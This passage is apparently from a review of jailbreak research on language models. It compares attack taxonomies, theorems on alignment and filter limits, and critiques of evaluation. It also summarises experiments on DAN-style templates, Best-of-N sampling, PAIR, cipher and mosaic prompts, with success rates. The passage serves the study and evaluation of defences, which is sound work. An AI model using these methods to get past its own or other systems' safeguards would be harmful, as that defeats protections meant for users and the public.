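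Both companies have long since replaced the models on which these success rates were measured, but the vocabulary is still in use. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a review that also covers models that accept images, presents the two failure modes as the mechanisms behind jailbreaks, with less caution than Wei and colleagues had shown. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why techniques that a model resists one at a time might succeed together. On this account, the combination is further from anything in the safety training. That is plausible, but the combinations of 2023 included prefix injection and refusal suppression as well as Base64, so a combination's success doesn't by itself show which cause was responsible.

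### From two causes to regions of the training data

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) restated the two causes in terms of training data and added a third. They treat the two-cause account as a prominent hypothesis and say that the reasons for failure are still poorly understood.

The scheme assigns each piece of pretraining text two imagined scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. The preference data used in safety training cover only part of this space. Competing objectives correspond to the region where helpful and harmful examples overlap, such as a dangerous explanation that is also a good answer to a student's question. Mismatched generalisation corresponds to the text that the preference data do not cover. The added cause, lack of robustness, concerns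 parts of the harmful region where safety training has some examples but too few. A small change of wording may turn a refusal into an answer in these parts, much as a small change of pixels turned an image's correct label into "ostrich". A fourth category holds attacks that mix causes, including those of Wei and colleagues.

The scheme also divides mismatched generalisation by where the attacker intervenes. An input-side attack makes the request unfamiliar, for example by writing it in a rare language or drawing a key word as a picture made of characters. A provider can screen such a request before the model answers, or check the answer afterwards. An output-side attack interferes with how the model generates its reply, for instance by prefilling the opening words or changing the sampling settings. The request may then be one that the safety training covered. Peláez-González and colleagues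 point out that screening the input helps little here, and that a provider does better not to offer those controls. This is probably the most practical distinction in any of the cause-based schemes for somebody designing an interface.

The causes are much harder to tell apart. Mismatched generalisation means that relevant safety examples are absent, and lack of robustness means that they are sparse, but an outsider usually cannot tell which is true of a commercial model. Wei and colleagues classified replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as mismatched generalisation, whereas Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as lack of robustness.

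The scheme can also put similar attacks in different categories. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) works like PAIR but explores several branches of revisions. Peláez-González and colleagues place PAIR under competing objectives, because its prompts give the target a secondary goal, and TAP under lack of robustness, because it paraphrases. Both choices are defensible, and a single run of either attack might well produce prompts of both kinds. The cause seems to depend more on the particular prompt and model than on the named method, so the scheme is more useful for devising defences than for classifying attacks.

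### Sorting by mechanism

The 2026 review by Xu and colleagues sorts 34 attacks into seven types by what the attacker does rather than by cause.

| Type | What the attack relies on | Attacks listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability-based | Signals such as token probabilities, classifier scores or gradients | 9 | GCG, the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues |
| Strategy-based | A manipulative ploy that a person devised | 8 | DAN |
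| LLM-based | Another language model that writes or revises prompts | 6 | PAIR |
| Multi-round | Several turns of conversation that build up to the request | 5 | Crescendo |
| Flaw-based | A specific weakness, such as poor handling of some languages | 3 | CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher |
| Shuffle-based | Small edits to the surface of the text | 2 | Best-of-N, which samples many altered copies |
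| Template-based | Complete prompts that the attacker mutates | 1 | GPTFuzzer |

These types are defined by different criteria. "Log-probability-based" describes the feedback, "LLM-based" describes a tool, and "multi-round" describes the shape of the conversation. An attack in which an attacker model conducts a long conversation therefore fits two types. Xu and colleagues classify such attacks by the mechanism they consider dominant, but another reviewer could reasonably choose differently.

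The remaining columns of their table avoid most of this problem because each covers a single property. Granularity records whether the attack builds its prompt token by token or as a whole. Access and feedback record what the attacker can see of the target and whether the attack needs replies to continue. The requirements column distinguishes attacks that train their own model, attacks that only call an existing one, and attacks that need nothing beyond the target. The strategy column separates prompts generated by an algorithm from prompts built mainly on human rules. Diversity is low if an attack can produce fewer than 10 variants for one request, medium if it can produce 10 to 100, and high if it can produce more than 100.

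Readers can combine these columns to answer practical questions. Someone whose service reveals only whether a prompt was blocked could look for attacks that need no feedback, and the table marks ten, including DAN and CipherChat. A team testing a filter that matches known prompts would care more about diversity, because such a filter handles ten variants better than several hundred.

The feedback column is coarse, however, because it marks both PAIR and best-of-N as needing iterative feedback. PAIR uses each reply to write the next prompt. Best-of-N samples its variants without using earlier replies, so presumably it needs feedback only to detect when one has worked. An attacker who could see no replies until the end could still send a batch of best-of-N variants, but could not run PAIR in its usual form.

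### Threat model first, then technique

Hong and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's access, as black-box or white-box, and then by technique. Under black-box access they list changes to the text of the prompt, search by heuristics or reinforcement learning, prompts written with the help of another model, and manipulation over several turns.

They differ from Xu and colleagues mainly in treating techniques as units that can be combined. One group, obfuscation and encoding, contains altered characters, encodings and ciphers, translation, and rewriting as code or markup. An attack that translates the lemonade question and then hides it in a code comment gets two labels. The largest combination in the 2023 tests would get several, whereas a scheme with one label per attack would classify it only by its most important technique. Because an attack can have several labels, the shares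 no longer add up to 100%, so nobody can use them to say that a certain percentage of attacks are "encoding attacks" and the rest are something else.

Hong and colleagues also describe the attacker separately from the attack. Their description covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability, stealth and budget, as well as the interaction pattern, which may be a single turn, several turns, or text planted in material the model will read later. They write these assumptions as machine-readable profiles so another team can run the same attack under the same conditions. By their account, only one of the seven earlier reviews in their comparison treats the threat model as a separate dimension.

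This is the most useful arrangement for deciding which attacks apply to a particular service. However, the review defines grey-box access but has only black-box and white-box categories at the top level of its attack taxonomy, so an attack that reads token probabilities from a commercial interface has no obvious place there.

### What the attack consumes

He et al. group attacks by resource use to compare them under equal budgets. Fixed templates are the simplest case. If an attack has eight templates and the target runs at temperature zero, it has nothing new to try after eight target calls, so a budget of 100 calls is no better than a budget of eight. Repeated sampling, as in best-of-N, can keep gaining from each extra call and needs no attacker model. Model-driven search uses both target calls and attacker-model calls, and methods differ in how they trade one for the other.

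The grouping predicts which attacks will benefit from a larger budget or suffer from a rate limit, but it reveals almost nothing about the target's weaknesses. CipherChat, CodeAttack and DeepInception are all fixed templates, but CipherChat encodes the request, CodeAttack rewrites it as a programming task, and DeepInception nests it in layers of fiction. A developer would probably need different training examples to counter each.

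### The same attack under different headings

The next table shows how six attacks are classified under three of the schemes. ReNeLLM, not described earlier, uses a language model to rewrite the request and then embeds the result in a harmless-looking task.

| Attack | Cause (Peláez-González and colleagues) | Mechanism (Xu and colleagues) | Resource use (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Lack of robustness; white-box | Log-probability-based; white-box | Model-driven; black-box |
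| GPTFuzzer | Not listed under this name | Template-based; black-box | Model-driven; black-box |
| ReNeLLM | Mixed | Strategy-based; black-box | Model-driven; black-box |
| PAIR | Competing objectives | LLM-based; black-box | Model-driven; black-box |
| CipherChat | Mismatched generalisation | Flaw-based; black-box | Fixed templates; black-box |
| DeepInception | Competing objectives | Multi-round; black-box | Fixed templates; black-box |

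Most differences in how reviews classify attacks are harmless. GPTFuzzer can accurately be called template-based, because it starts from prompts that people wrote, or model-driven, because it searches by using a language model to mutate them. A reviewer may classify DeepInception as a conversation when focusing on its layers of fiction, or as a template when focusing on its fixed wording.

The disagreement over AutoDAN is more serious, because it concerns whether an attacker needs access to the target model's internals. The method starts with handwritten jailbreak prompts and evolves them, keeping the variants that score best. Two reviews class it as white-box. He et al. include it among black-box attacks, under a protocol in which the attacker sees only the target's inputs and outputs. The version they ran presumably scored its variants without the target's internal signals, which would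 make it an importantly different attack. It came last among the seven model-driven attacks they tested. AutoDAN may be weak in general, or only when it lacks the information it was designed to use.

Peláez-González and colleagues list two unrelated methods called AutoDAN, one that evolves whole prompts and one that uses gradients to write readable suffixes. They also list AutoDAN-Turbo, which is black-box. Anyone reporting a result "for AutoDAN" therefore needs to specify which of the three methods was used.

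### What happens to claims about "black-box attacks"

These disagreements affect any general claim about black-box attacks. Xu and colleagues mark 28 of their 34 attacks as black-box, including three that use a surrogate model. All three belong to the log-probability-based type, and one is the attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose label is in dispute. Xu and colleagues list that attack as black-box in their table but call it a white-box process when they discuss its high cost.

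Peláez-González and colleagues use yet another division, grouping grey-box access with white-box. Their white-box column includes a 2023 method from a paper with "Universal Black Box Jailbreaking" in its title. They describe it as evolving a suffix using either log probabilities or the similarity between the reply and a target text. The log-probability version is grey-box by most definitions, but the similarity version appears to need only the reply.

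Reclassifying a few attacks changes counts fairly little, but it can change averages more. Moving the three surrogate attacks out of the black-box group lowers its share in the table of Xu and colleagues from 82% to 74%, so most of the attacks listed there are still black-box. But suppose a review covers four attacks that each succeed on 30% of requests using only the model's replies, and a fifth that succeeds on 90% using token probabilities. The average success rate for black-box attacks is 42% if the review counts the fifth as black-box and 30% if it doesn't.

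Advice to providers also depends on the label. Hiding token probabilities would affect just one of the five attacks, but a provider who read only that black-box attacks succeed 42% of the time could not tell this.

### What reviews can and cannot establish

A careful review is good evidence of what researchers have tried. In Xu and colleagues' table, 23 of the 34 methods are log-probability-based, strategy-based or LLM-based attacks. Six of the 34 have no public code, which makes them harder to check. Hong and colleagues collected 445,752 distinct jailbreak entries from 14 sources and labelled them by tactic, so others can look for gaps in a defence's coverage. Reviews also supply the terms people use to compare attacks, and Wei and colleagues' terms have been more influential than any of the success rates they reported.

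A count of published methods doesn't measure how often people use them or how well they work. Xu and colleagues say their three largest types dominate because they are effective, general and easy to execute, but other explanations fit the same count. For example, researchers may publish variations on GCG because its code is available, and a journal has little reason to accept a paper on an old role-play prompt, even if many people still use it. Peláez-González and colleagues conclude that mixed attacks are "the most persistent threat". Their taxonomy shows that mixed attacks exist and explains why a defence against one cause might miss them, but measuring persistence would require testing them on successive models.

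Reviews are least reliable when they repeat success rates from the papers they cover. Hong and colleagues open by saying that recent attacks succeed more than 90% of the time on models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and cite four papers for this. A page later they complain that the field reports success in incompatible measures, including raw jailbreak rates, policy-violation scores and vaguely defined "toxicity". That complaint also applies to their own 90% figure. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier reviews, benchmarks and frameworks judged attacks by success rate alone, so readers often have no other number to check it against.

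A review could accurately quote any of three success rates against GPT-4 from the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues: 22% for prefix injection, 94% for the largest combination of attacks, or 100% for requests on which at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. The last figure allows up to 28 attempts per request, so it would be misleading beside another paper's rate for a single attempt.

An attack's reported success rate can also depend heavily on how the judge defines success. Wei and colleagues tested requests encoded in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 16% of these requests, refused 22%, and gave an unclear response to the other 62%, mostly, it seems, because it couldn't read the cipher reliably. A judge that counted everything except a refusal as a success would have reported a 78% success rate. For Claude,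 the same rule would have raised the rate from 3% to 94%. A review using the higher figures would have ranked ROT13 among the strongest attacks of its time, even though the attacker usually received nothing usable.

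## Theory and argument: what can be proved, and whether the problem is well defined

A success rate measures only the attacks somebody tried, and a model that resists all of them may still fail against a new one. Some researchers have therefore looked for proofs that apply to every safety-trained model or every filter of a given kind. Others doubt that the problem is defined well enough for success rates to show progress.

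### A badly behaved component inside the model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's alignment is then the average score of the sentences it produces. They write the probability that the model assigns to a text s as a mixture of two components:

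M(s) = α · M₋(s) + (1 − α) · M₊(s).

M₋ is the badly behaved component, M₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of M₋ before any prompt. The components might reflect, for example, the ruder and politer sources in the training data. This formula alone is a weak assumption, because any distribution can be split in two. The theorem adds two conditions. First, M₋'s average score must be at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. Second, M₋ must remain distinguishable from M₊, which means that however much text M₋ has already produced, the logarithm of the ratio between the two components' probabilities for its next sentence must average more than β.

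Under these conditions, for any small ε, some prompt pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A sufficient length for that prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a text came from M₋ start at α/(1 − α), and each sentence typical of M₋ multiplies them by roughly e^β. After enough such sentences M₋ dominates, and the model continues the text as M₋ would. With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, 9 sentences suffice if α is one in a million, and 16 suffice if it is one in a trillion. Safety training that makes the bad component a million times rarer therefore adds only seven sentences to the prompt length that the proof guarantees is sufficient.

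Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three other settings, two of which need stronger assumptions.

| Setting | Effect on the sufficient prompt length |
|---|---|
| The provider samples n replies and returns the best-behaved one | Adds (log n)/β sentences |
| The provider puts a fixed system prompt first | Grows in proportion to the system prompt's length |
| The attacker spreads the prompt over a conversation | Grows with the amount of text in the model's replies |

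Conversation can hinder the attacker because a refusal becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes M₊ more probable.

"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" tests its proposed mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract M₋, the badly behaved component, from a real model, so the experiment used a copy fine-tuned to display a bad behaviour and took the prompt from that copy's sentences. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, close to the three predicted from the fitted values. A default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The fitted β, which measures how distinguishable the bad behaviour is from the good, was about five times higher for the chat model than for its pretrained counterpart. The paper conjectures that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

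The result depends on M₋ staying both bad and distinct after every prompt. A positive α is a reasonable assumption, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. It is much less clear that a commercial chat model contains such a persistent component for each topic its policy forbids, and the experiments relied on a stand-in. The theorem also leaves out filters and limits on prompt length, which many deployed services have. A low score is not necessarily a jailbreak either, because a model can score low by being rude without answering the lemonade question.

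### Counting the possible replies

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, model something closer to a jailbreak. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as a lemonade recipe, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept, and the concept alone determines which replies are possible. Suppose there are n possible replies, some harmful and some safe. For each prompt, the model assigns these replies probabilities that sum to 1, and each possible assignment is a point in a geometric space called a simplex.

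A point lies in the harmful zone if the harmful replies together have at least some small probability t. With t = 0.01, an attacker would need about 100 samples on average to get one harmful reply. The attacker can choose a query that moves the point a distance r towards this zone. Su and colleagues prove that the plain request or some rewording of it reaches the harmful zone with probability at least

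1 − κ × (1 − Φ(a + r√(n − 1))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a rises with the share of the n replies that are harmful. The factor κ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the part of the simplex that the attacker cannot push into the harmful zone. The probability is taken over the different models that training might have produced, so it isn't the chance that a given prompt works on a given model.

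The proof compares volumes, adapting an argument about image classifiers. When n is large and many replies are harmful, almost every point in the simplex lies in the harmful zone or within r of it, where the attacker can reach. A model picked at random from the whole simplex would therefore almost certainly be vulnerable.

But training does not pick models at random, and κ accounts for this. Suppose the region out of reach makes up 0.1% of the volume. If κ is 10, the theorem guarantees a jailbreak with probability 99%. If κ is 1,000, the guarantee falls to zero. Safety training is meant to put models in that region. Su and colleagues titled the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but they state that it assumes training hasn't concentrated models in an extremely safe area. They consider such concentration unrealistic because a training corpus contains far more wordings of a harmful answer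 than the number of refusals anyone could write. This is a reason to expect that concentrating models there is difficult, but it doesn't provide an estimate of κ for any real model.

Two other assumptions matter for a deployed service. The first is that harmful replies remain possible after safety training. This is plausible, and Su and colleagues cite experiments in which changing only the sampling settings drew such replies from safety-trained models. The second is that rewording can move the model by r towards the harmful zone, but this assumes part of what an attack has to achieve. Only experiments can show how large r is for a particular commercial model. The framework covers only single messages and treats the notion of harm as fixed.

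The theory suggested changing the training penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, a penalty that Wei and colleagues had already linked to failures of safety training. For harmful prompts, Su and colleagues measured drift from an earlier version of the model that had received the same prompt plus a safety reminder. Average attack success on one open model fell from 42% to 37% on one set of requests and from 28% to 21% on another, while a general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. These results fit the theory, but a safety reminder during training might also help for simpler reasons.

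### What a filter cannot decide

Neither theorem models a separate filter. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter could reliably enforce rules about meaning, such as "no instructions for illegal acts", rather than a list of banned words.

Glukhov and colleagues first argue that no filter can recognise every piece of malicious code. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and they acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers or to prompts of bounded length. They cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

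The second result does apply to texts of bounded length. Suppose a filter blocks a lemonade recipe but permits the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". Some cipher turns the recipe into that sentence. If the model can apply any cipher a user describes, it may have produced the sentence by encoding the recipe, and a user with the key could decode it. Glukhov and colleagues require a filter to treat an encoded text like the original whenever the recipient can decode it. A filter that has no information about which keys the user holds must therefore block the cat sentence and, by the same reasoning, every other sentence, so it can only permit everything or block everything.

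The proof assumes a model that can carry out any encoding and a filter that checks only the output. The GPT-4 of 2023 often failed even at ROT13, although a model with a code interpreter comes much closer to the first assumption. Many services also screen the input, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover a filter that checks both input and output. The proof also rules out only a filter that never makes mistakes, and a provider may accept some errors. A user normally has to choose the code before seeing the answer, so the encoded recipe would probably look like gibberish rather than a sentence about a cat. A provider could block gibberish, though this would inconvenience some legitimate users.

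### Harmful content from harmless answers

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no code, which they call a mosaic prompt. The user divides a forbidden task into innocent parts, requests each in a separate conversation, and combines the answers. If lemonade recipes were forbidden, a user could ask how to juice citrus fruit, how to dissolve sugar in water, and how much water to add to a sour concentrate, and no single answer would be a lemonade recipe. The researchers' own examples are malicious programs built from functions that also have ordinary uses.

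The attack only works if the user knows how to fit the parts together. A model that outputs single letters of the alphabet technically supplies the parts of any text, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text. The danger depends on how much of the difficulty lies in getting the parts rather than assembling them, and Glukhov and colleagues say it needs to be assessed case by case.

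They also show that, in principle, a user could extract a forbidden text through a filter that permits just two different replies. One reply stands for 0 and the other for 1, and the user requests the text one binary digit at a time. This is a theoretical worst case and hardly a practical attack, since a 500-character recipe would take about 4,000 calls to the target model at eight digits per character, and the model would have to compose the same recipe every time.

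The assumptions behind ordinary mosaic prompts fit deployed services better than those of either theorem about filters, since the attacker needs only a service that answers harmless questions. Mosaic prompts also fall outside the usual formal statement of a jailbreak, because the judge evaluates J(M(T(P)), P) for one response at a time and no single response answers P. An evaluation could therefore record a success rate of 0% even though the attacker obtained everything they needed.

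A provider can examine an account's history as well as each response, although an attacker may open several accounts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a better classifier alone cannot solve the problem of misuse, so providers should treat it as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

### The argument that the field is not making progress

Rando and colleagues make a broader complaint in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The criticism comes from inside the field, since two of the four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and one of the four, Carlini, helped set the standards for evaluating attacks on image classifiers.

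Image classifiers are still not reliably robust to small changes after a decade of research, even though researchers have an exact test for success and a limit on pixel changes. Many evaluations of defences have also lacked rigour. Jailbreak research has no such test or limit. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers rely on a judge, often another language model that makes errors of its own. No defender can certify that a model is safe against all attacks, because the inputs are unlimited. Methods of searching for the worst prompt are also weak, so a failed attack may mean only that the search missed a prompt that works. Unannounced updates to commercial systems may prevent another team from repeating the test.

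Together, these problems often prevent an outsider from telling why a published success rate has changed. If it falls from 60% to 20%, the model may have become safer, the judge stricter or the attack weaker, or the provider may have patched the particular prompts that researchers published. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see almost no improvement in the worst case, which matters most if a single success could do serious damage.

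Two objections are to the attack framing itself, which neither defines harm nor limits the inputs. Stronger search or a frozen model would not resolve them. Weak search and silent model updates are faults of current practice. Researchers can build better attacks, and providers could keep dated versions of their systems available for testing.

### Asking a model to repeat supplied text

"Any input that yields harmful content" is a poor definition of an attack, as a trivial case from Rando and colleagues illustrates. An attacker pastes a complete lemonade recipe into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. The reply is a usable recipe, so the judge returns 1. Someone who did this for every base request could report a success rate near 100% without learning anything from the model.

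One fix is to count only content that the attacker did not supply. This excludes the pasted recipe, but an attacker might supply half the recipe and ask for the rest, or supply a faulty one and ask for corrections. The judge would then have to measure how much the model contributed. The exclusion is also too broad for some policies. A provider that forbids slurs may object to the model repeating one no matter who typed it first. The right exclusion seems to depend on the kind of harm, so a single rule for all base requests is unlikely to work.

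The same definition counts repetition as a success even though it gives the attacker nothing new, and misses mosaic prompts, which give the attacker something new without producing disallowed content. A definition based on what the attacker gains would handle both cases better, but to apply it a judge would need to know what the attacker already knew and which other conversations took place.

### Replies to the complaint

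One opposing view that Rando and colleagues present is that the vagueness comes from working on the real problem. On this view, researchers always knew that the pixel limit was a simplification, and they could invent similar limits for text, such as only allowing attacks that add a prefix of fixed length. Most choose to study attackers without such limits because real attackers have none.

Another view is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than classifier errors, because a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and they cite later work by Glukhov and others on splitting a harmful request into harmless questions. This again makes the forbidden output hard to define.

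Some researchers would settle for layers of safeguards that make failure rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but warn that outsiders cannot properly test defences that are complicated and secret.

They also concede that demonstrating an attack is valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can quantify "harmful" precisely. A specialist who reads a working set of dangerous instructions can recognise the failure without a general definition. Their objection applies most strongly to claims of scientific progress, such as a ranking of defences or a trend over several years. For such claims, they recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions.

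### Limiting attacks by fluency and computation

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) propose a well-defined version of the problem in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They note that existing attacks vary greatly in how natural their prompts look and how much computation they use, so their success rates are not directly comparable. In their threat model, the attacker sends one message to a model with a safety-oriented system prompt, the message must resemble ordinary text, and the evaluator reports the total number of arithmetic operations used in the attack.

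The measure of resemblance to ordinary text uses counts of adjacent token pairs in a collection of a trillion tokens. For every window of eight tokens in the prompt, the probability of each token given the one before it is estimated from these counts. The window's perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of these seven probabilities, so rare pairs raise it. A prompt is admissible if the perplexity of every window is below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Anyone can look up which pair of tokens caused a rejection, and the measure is the same for every target model.

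The limit stopped almost all the prompts from two attacks that produce gibberish, GCG and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. But it gave little protection once Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to respect it. Across ten open models, random search's success rate fell only from 89% without the limit to 82% with it, and GCG's from 28% to 24%. PAIR, whose prompts were already fluent, stayed at 13%. Under a stricter threshold, the best attack on Llama-2-7B reached only about 25%, but that threshold also rejects 5% of ordinary text.

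Unlike the pixel limit, a fluency limit doesn't require the attacker to stay close to an original input, so any fluent text may replace the base request, even a request to repeat a pasted recipe. The limit also depends on the language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 test requests, the filter rejected 29% of them in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. This threat model would therefore often exclude attacks in plain Finnish, even though a real attacker could use them.

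These shortcomings matter less for comparing attacks under fixed conditions, as Boreiko and colleagues set out to do. Their threat model meets the request for a well-defined problem, except that it still needs a judge. They remark that a judge able to detect jailbreaks perfectly would in effect solve the jailbreak problem, presumably because a provider could run it on every reply. This is only partly true, because their judge reads the base request alongside the response, while a provider sees the rewritten prompt but not the base request. A mosaic would also get past a judge that reads one reply at a time.

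### The call for a standard attack

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, address the weakness of the search. They argue that a flawed attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and that research on image classifiers largely overcame this with standard attacks such as AutoAttack, which gave everyone the same demanding baseline. Jailbreak research has no equivalent. They propose one of their own and list six properties that a standard attack should have:

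- it needs only black-box access, since most of the systems of interest are closed;
- it transfers to other models and to requests that it was not prepared on;
- it adjusts itself using signals from the target, including any filters;
- it requires little manual work for each new target and few target calls;
- it uses a modest amount of computation;
- it aims at seriously harmful replies, not merely at avoiding a refusal, and it improves as the attacker spends more.

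An "adapting" attack adjusts automatically, whereas experts design fully adaptive attacks by hand against one particular defence. Hand-designed attacks may be stronger, but few teams can build one for every defence. A shared automatic attack would at least stop researchers from testing a new defence only against attacks that it happens to block.

Unlike AutoAttack, a standard jailbreak attack would need a judge to decide whether it had succeeded, and Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's biases can shape what their attack learns. Developers might also train their models against the standard attack in particular, and its success rate would then fall faster than the real risk. This should be less of a problem for an attack that adjusts to each target than for a fixed list of prompts, although it would still explore only part of the possible inputs.

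A standard attack also requires providers to allow the tests. Limbach and colleagues report that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons and tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider does not disclose how its content filter works.

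## Attack experiments: how methods vary the prompt and use the replies

An attack method is a search procedure. The attacker writes and sends a prompt, may learn something from the reply, and decides whether to try again. Methods differ in what they change from one prompt to the next and in how much of the reply they use.

| Family | What changes between attempts | What the attacker sees | How this affects the next prompt |
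|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | The template around the request | Nothing the search uses | It doesn't |
| Repeated sampling (Best-of-N) | Random surface details | Whether an attempt succeeded | It doesn't, except that a success ends the search |
| Model-driven search (PAIR, TAP) | The whole prompt | The full reply and a score | An attacker model rewrites the prompt |
| Evolutionary search | Parts of existing prompts | A score for each prompt | High-scoring prompts become the basis for new ones |
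| Multi-turn conversation (Crescendo) | The next message | The full reply | The next message builds on the reply, or replaces a refused one |
| Surrogate transfer | The tokens of a suffix | Nothing until the final attempt | Signals from the surrogate model guide each change |

A verified success shows that a weakness exists for a particular model version, system prompt, set of requests and budget. It is poor evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because researchers choose the requests and make repeated attempts at each one. The original experiments are also weak evidence about which method is best, because the researchers who propose an attack choose its budget and judge, and usually decide how to run the rival methods too. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates describe older models, although researchers still use the procedures.

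### Fixed templates

A fixed template is a prompt with a gap for the base request. The attacker fills the gap in one template at a time, sends each result to the target model in a single call, and stops when one succeeds or the templates run out.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tested the ten most successful templates from a public website on 100 requests. The average template succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, but on only 20% against GPT-3.5, 3% against GPT-4 and 0% against Llama 2 and two Claude models. A typical template from the site would presumably have done worse.

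The best-known templates work far less well on newer models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested three persona templates, including DAN, with up to five queries for each of 100 requests. Each template succeeded on at least 95% of requests against Vicuna and on at most 1% against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the plain request five times succeeded more often on the two newer models, at 7% and 5%. Luo and Han suggest that developers have trained newer models to resist fixed personas.

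Other templates still worked in the same tests. One that hides the request inside a structured task succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 queries each. The decline of persona templates is therefore weak evidence that templates using other disguises have become less effective.

An attacker can also use feedback to choose among templates without rewriting any of them. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) does this with bandit algorithms, which try different templates and gradually use the successful ones more often. When the researchers removed the 60 best templates and left only the ten worst, bandit algorithms still succeeded on about 50% of requests, averaged over 15 target models, compared with about 20% for choosing without feedback.

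### Repeated sampling

Best-of-N sends many slightly different copies of one request until one succeeds. For text, it randomly changes individual characters, such as by altering capitals, but keeps the request readable. The attacker uses each reply only to decide whether to stop, but a judge has to read every reply to make that decision.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, applied it to 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of disallowed requests, with up to 10,000 copies of each. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers reviewed every reply that it flagged. They accepted incomplete answers if the information was relevant. They tested eight text models, including these three:

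| Target | Success with one plain request | Success within 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not given here | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 50% |

They switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. The Gemini result therefore doesn't apply to a service that keeps the filter on.

With only 100 copies, the attack still succeeded on 41% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against GPT-4o. The GPT-4o run cost $9. A later study by He and colleagues measured a reasonably close 54.5% against GPT-4o with 100 target calls, using 200 requests and a different judge.

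#### How success grows with the number of samples

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ.

N is the number of copies, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in N divides −log(ASR) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rates of 41% at 100 copies and 78% at 10,000 imply a factor of about 1.9, and so a rate of about 62% at 1,000 copies. When the researchers fitted the formula to the first 1,000 copies and predicted the result at 10,000, their predictions for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to attack.

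The success rate can grow this way even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose a third of the requests succeed with probability 1/10 per attempt, another third with probability 1/100, and the rest with probability 1/1,000. The expected success rate is 25% after 10 attempts, 58% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts is enough to succeed on most of a harder group, although the chance per attempt stays the same for every request. There is no harder group after the third, and by 10,000 attempts almost all requests have succeeded.

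*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. It finds that the faster growth at large N, which other researchers had interpreted as a change in the law, is consistent with the limited number of requests in the test sets. The toy example shows how this could happen, since failures disappear quickly once attacks start to succeed on the hardest request in a finite set. Extrapolating one order of magnitude beyond the data may still be useful, but predicting that all requests will eventually succeed depends on requests that nobody has tested.

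#### What the random changes contribute

Altering a request's text works better than repeating it unchanged. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, trying 500 altered copies of each request succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for 500 unaltered repetitions. The attack also worked at temperature zero, where sampling adds little randomness, although this setting lowered success rates for text after 10,000 copies by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

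Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in which changes worked. When they sent successful text prompts again at temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average. Many of the successes were partly due to chance, so an attacker who shared such a prompt could not guarantee that it would work.

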